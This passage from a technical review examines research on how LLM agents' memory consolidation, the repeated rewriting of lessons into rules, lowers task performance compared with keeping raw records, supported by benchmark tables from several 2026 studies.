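The larger set gives better evidence of damage:

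| 33 puzzles, ten runs | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| Memory after 1 round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Memory after 10 rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because both figures are for the same puzzles, with memory. The fall is also about three times as large as the variation between runs.

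After one round of rules, results on individual puzzles changed more than the average did. GPT-5.4 failed 11 puzzles in all ten runs, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time to reach that average. Without memory, it solved those 22 at most 63% of the time. The first round of rules therefore helped with some puzzles while making others almost impossible, and further rounds removed much of the benefit.

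### Scores that rise and then fall

In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini reusable procedures drawn from earlier purchases. The model succeeded in 64% of 50 new shopping tasks when the procedures came from 8 examples, but in only 20% when they came from 128, the same as without memory. The success rate did not fall this sharply when the agent read records of the purchases instead of procedures. One procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" without buying anything, and deleting that procedure raised the success rate.

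In another experiment, a coding agent managed its own memory and could inspect, revise or delete any entry. The researchers ran it with four recent models and tested each on 50 puzzles.

| Accuracy (%) | No memory | Best checkpoint | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models did worse at the end than at their best checkpoint. The researchers describe every model as falling to or below its level without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above it. The best checkpoint is also partly a matter of luck, like the winning prompt in a search. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its score without memory. The results are stronger evidence that the benefit of memory faded in these agents than that memory did lasting harm.

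Prompt length probably does not explain the losses. Adding unrelated puzzles until the prompt grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 3.6 points, although this comparison did not include an unpadded prompt. GEPA did improve accuracy with a damaged memory, from 47.9% to 66.3%, using a prompt instructing the model to treat the stored rules as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

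### How a rewrite damages a rule

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes of lower performance. The model may merge cases that need different rules, drop the conditions that limit a rule, or fit its rules too closely to a narrow stream of cases.

The 19 puzzles show how merging rules can go wrong. They came from six families with different ways of choosing which objects to change, but after ten rounds the memory held only one rule, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. A new puzzle required only erasing every object of one colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved it on all ten test grids. With the rule, it wrote a program that looked for a frame and failed on all ten.

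In ALFWorld, a simulated household, repeated rewriting removed the condition from a rule about a desk lamp. In an early version of the memory, the rule was to use the lamp for tasks that involve looking at an object in the light. After 200 updates, 21 of the 38 entries included the instruction "Always illuminate targets with the desklamp", though only 8 of the 48 test tasks needed it. The largest of the three models using this memory solved 41 tasks with the original version and 22 with the final one, compared with 19 without memory. GPT-5.4 wrote the original memory, but the much smaller GPT-5-nano rewrote it, so a stronger model might have preserved more.

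The researchers tested a narrow stream of puzzles by repeatedly giving the model puzzles from one family. It continued to solve exact repeats but failed on simple variants, as expected from a rule that patches only specific cases. In this setting, a rule can become less useful even as its wording becomes more abstract. On a task that involved recolouring the largest object, GPT-5-mini's first rule mentioned size. After 50 rewrites, the rule referred only to the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader could no longer tell which property to measure.

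A single update can also lower performance a lot. In another ALFWorld run, GPT-5-nano merged 50 memory entries into one general procedure. The three models using the memory then solved 6, 10 and 13 fewer of the 48 tasks, though all still did better than without memory.

### Which part of the update causes the loss

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these losses by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see and do during each update. The model processed one solved puzzle at a time, and they tested the resulting memory on 50 new puzzles from the same families. The model's accuracy without memory was 38.6%.

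| Procedure | Sees earlier rules | Edits rules | Deletes rules | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rewriting | Yes | Yes | Yes | 43.2 |
| Adding only | Yes | No | No | 50.0 |
| Adding and deleting | Yes | No | Yes | 64.0 |
| Adding only, earlier rules hidden | No | No | No | 70.0 |
| Raw records, no consolidation | – | – | – | 76.6 |

Default rewriting still improved accuracy over no memory, but by less than 5 points. Raw records improved it by 38 points, so rewriting lost most of the available benefit.

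Evidence is mixed for the researchers' claim that editing existing rules is the most damaging step. Preventing edits alone raised accuracy by 6.8 points, about as much as the default method varied between runs. When the model could still delete rules, accuracy was 20.8 points above the default. Hiding the earlier rules from a model that could only add new ones raised accuracy by another 20 points, which suggests that old rules can distort new ones even if the model never edits them.

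Hiding the earlier rules is impractical because the model then writes many duplicates. With batches of eight puzzles, hiding them also did not improve accuracy, and the memory eventually became too long for the model to read.

The last gap, from 70.0% for rules written without seeing earlier ones to 76.6% for raw records, may have little to do with consolidation. The researchers attribute it to information lost when the model first turns a solution into a rule. But it could come from the program code in the raw records, since records in ordinary language scored 70.4%.

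### Learning from failures instead of solutions

Many of these experiments used correct solutions or successful runs as input. They show that models can damage useful lessons by rewriting them, but they don't measure how much worse the damage is when the lessons come from failures. In real use, the first diagnosis of a failure may be wrong, and later rewriting may distort it further.

In one run on 200 puzzles, Zhang and colleagues included failed programs and their wrong outputs, expecting GPT-5.4 to use them to remove bad rules. Instead, two of its five final rules described a kind of puzzle that didn't exist, in which the solver had to shift the strokes of a letter-like shape. The researchers traced these rules to an erroneous line of code that recurred in failed programs and that the model had mistaken for a deliberate method.

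*More Memory, Worse Agents* compares rules from failures with guidance from successes more directly. Before each task, the system retrieves records of similar tasks and can turn them into temporary guidance in one of three ways:

- **Imitation:** extract reusable patterns of action from up to five successful runs.
- **Planning:** extract an overall strategy from up to five successful runs.
- **Avoidance:** write rules about what not to do from up to five failed runs, with one success for contrast if available.

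It discards the guidance after the task, so errors can't build up through rewriting. In a constructed example, an agent tries to heat a tomato that it isn't holding, and the model writes a rule against heating an object before picking it up.

In tests of each kind of guidance by itself with Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model, imitation did best on WebShop and planning did best on ALFWorld. Avoidance rules did best on neither, so this comparison gives no reason to rely only on failures.

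The best system still used avoidance rules. It chose among the three kinds of guidance and the unedited records based on what had worked on similar tasks. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it succeeded in 54.0% of WebShop tasks and 96.0% of ALFWorld tasks, more than with any single kind of guidance. The table shows how often it chose imitation and avoidance with each model, including on ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory.

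| Share of tasks, imitation / avoidance (%) | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 15 / 29 | 13 / 21 | 23 / 22 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 28 / 22 | 53 / 14 | 28 / 18 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29 / 21 | 39 / 19 | 25 / 20 |

Llama, the weakest of the three models when run without memory, used avoidance rules more than imitation on two of the three collections. This may be partly because a weak agent has few successes to imitate, while a strong one has few failures to learn from. How often each option was used is only a rough guide to its usefulness, because the system also tried every option during its first three rounds and sometimes chose at random later.

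### Rules against raw records

The same experiments compare stored rules with records of complete runs. The table shows average success after ten rounds of learning, across nine combinations of model and task collection.

| Memory | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6 |
| Stored rules | 49.0 |
| Records and stored rules | 49.3 |
| Records | 53.5 |
| Records, with temporary guidance when chosen | 59.9 |

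Stored rules raised success by about 8 points on average compared with no memory, but records did better than rules in seven of the nine combinations. Adding rules to the records lowered success in seven of the nine, including all three with Llama. The rules' content may not fully explain these drops, because the two kinds of memory shared a limited space in the prompt and the rules may have displaced useful records.

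The effect of a rule-writing method can depend heavily on the model. ExpeL, an older method, raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate on ALFWorld from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

The researchers also changed their own system to store its guidance for later tasks instead of discarding it. The success rate fell in all four combinations they tested. On ALFWorld, it fell from 54.7% to 26.7% with Llama and from 96.0% to 92.7% with Qwen.

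Screening rules before storing them only partly solved the problem. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 screen new rules raised the success rate of an agent that relied on stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to the system with temporary guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Rules that help an agent with a poor memory can apparently hurt one with a better memory, although these figures have no uncertainty estimates.

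Raw records can preserve mistakes too. If a bad rule causes an agent to act wrongly, the record of that run may lead the model to write the same rule again, even after someone deletes the original. *More Memory, Worse Agents* calls this error reproduction. In most of six settings, new rules were more likely to be linked to poor results if they came from runs that had used other rules linked to poor results. This is only a correlation, which difficult tasks could produce by affecting both the old and the new rules.

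Zhang and colleagues also found records to be a strong baseline. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 51.6% without memory, 75.3% with the best of three rule-writing methods, and 91.1% with the records. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 50.5%, 60.4% and 81.9%. The result was less consistent on AppWorld's simulated phone apps, where one rule-writing method beat every version of the records with two of the four models. A model had first summarised each run to make the records, so the comparison is partly between keeping cases separate and merging them.

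All these tests used new tasks from collections the agent had already practised on, which favours detailed records. Kim and colleagues instead used memories from other kinds of programming and found that general insights worked slightly better than detailed records.

### How many rules a model can use

In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), IBM researchers studied how much advice to give an agent. Each model wrote short lessons from its own runs on AppWorld and merged them only if they gave equivalent advice. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each model completed without memory and with all of its merged lessons. The test set had 168 tasks, but Gemma's figures cover only 164.

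| Model | Rules | No memory | All rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 207 | 92.3 | 95.2 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5 | 72 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 191 | 79.8 | 89.3 | +9.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87 | 63.4 | 64.6 | +1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 199 | 39.9 | 51.2 | +11.3 |

No model did worse with the full set of rules than without memory. The evidence for giving a weak model fewer rules comes from gpt-oss-120b, which reached 55.4% with about 29 rules selected for each task, solving seven more tasks than with all 199 rules. This gain is only slightly above the threshold of about five tasks below which the researchers treat differences as noise. They also compared the options on the test tasks, which biases the comparison towards whichever option scored best. Gemma, the second-weakest model, did worse with a small selection, so a weak model does not necessarily need fewer rules.

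DeepSeek gained less from shorter lists of rules. When the researchers asked it for a small set of highly relevant rules, it produced 12 that read well and raised success by 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 points for all 191. Of the 191 rules, 144 each came from a single lesson. With only the other 47, the gain was 5.9 points, or six fewer successful tasks than with the full list. The single-lesson rules therefore seem to have helped, though this difference is only just above the noise.

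A second experiment more strongly supports keeping the longer list. GLM-5.3-Flash, running in IBM's assistant CUGA, completed 87.8% of tasks without memory, 88.4% with the 29 rules that recurred most often, and 93.2% with all 164. Each condition was run twice, and both runs with all the rules scored higher than any run under the other two conditions. However, longer lists increase token use. DeepSeek processed 78% more tokens per task with all 191 rules and 27% more with 47.

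These results also concern rules from ordinary experience more than rules from failures. Of DeepSeek's 290 original lessons, only 62 came from failed runs.

Recurrence is a poor guide to whether a lesson is correct. Under one rule drawn from many runs, an agent reading results one page at a time was to keep requesting pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had solved without memory. After a person changed the rule to set an explicit limit and continue until a page came back empty, the agent completed the task. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that such a system should not run unattended without some check on the correctness or age of its rules. A filter that keeps rules because they recur, such as TextReg's, could accept the same mistake.

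### Keeping records without keeping everything in the prompt

Raw records can't grow forever, but Jayaram and colleagues give a more specific reason to consolidate them. If five tasks teach the same lesson, a search for relevant memories may return five copies and leave no room for anything else. They therefore consider consolidation necessary for finding useful advice, as well as a way to save money.

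This is a good reason to remove duplicates, but a weaker reason to keep rewriting everything. An agent can also store many records and read only a few. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, the system retrieved five records by default. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on ALFWorld, it succeeded in 86.0% of tasks with one record, 96.0% with five and 91.3% with ten. Writing temporary guidance did not increase the average number of model calls, partly because the agent needed fewer steps on some tasks.

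Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that could keep up to 50 or 100 solved puzzles in memory, delete old ones, or turn them into rules. It filled most of its memory with solutions and wrote few rules. The solutions alone provided nearly all of the benefit, while the rules alone never did better than having no memory. Using both added a few points in one comparison, but an agent that could only keep or delete solutions did at least as well as one that could also write rules.

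These puzzles came from only six families, so 50 examples could cover each family several times. An assistant that handles thousands of kinds of requests would need either a much larger store or rules that cover many cases. Finding the right record also becomes harder as the store grows.

Another option is to wait for more evidence before rewriting. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 steps for different numbers of puzzles per update, with and without required consolidation.

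| Puzzles per update | Consolidation required (%) | Consolidation optional (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| 8 | 47.8 | 39.8 |
| 32 | 59.0 | 55.4 |

Larger updates worked best under both conditions, probably because the model could compare more cases before grouping them. Making consolidation optional helped with single puzzles but not with larger groups, so a model can't be relied on to rewrite its rules at the right time. Even the best result was well below the 76.6% with raw records. A developer could keep the records, delay consolidation and compare each new set of rules with the old one before replacing it. Linking each rule to its evidence, as WikiTrace does, would also let the model recover a condition that a rewrite had dropped.
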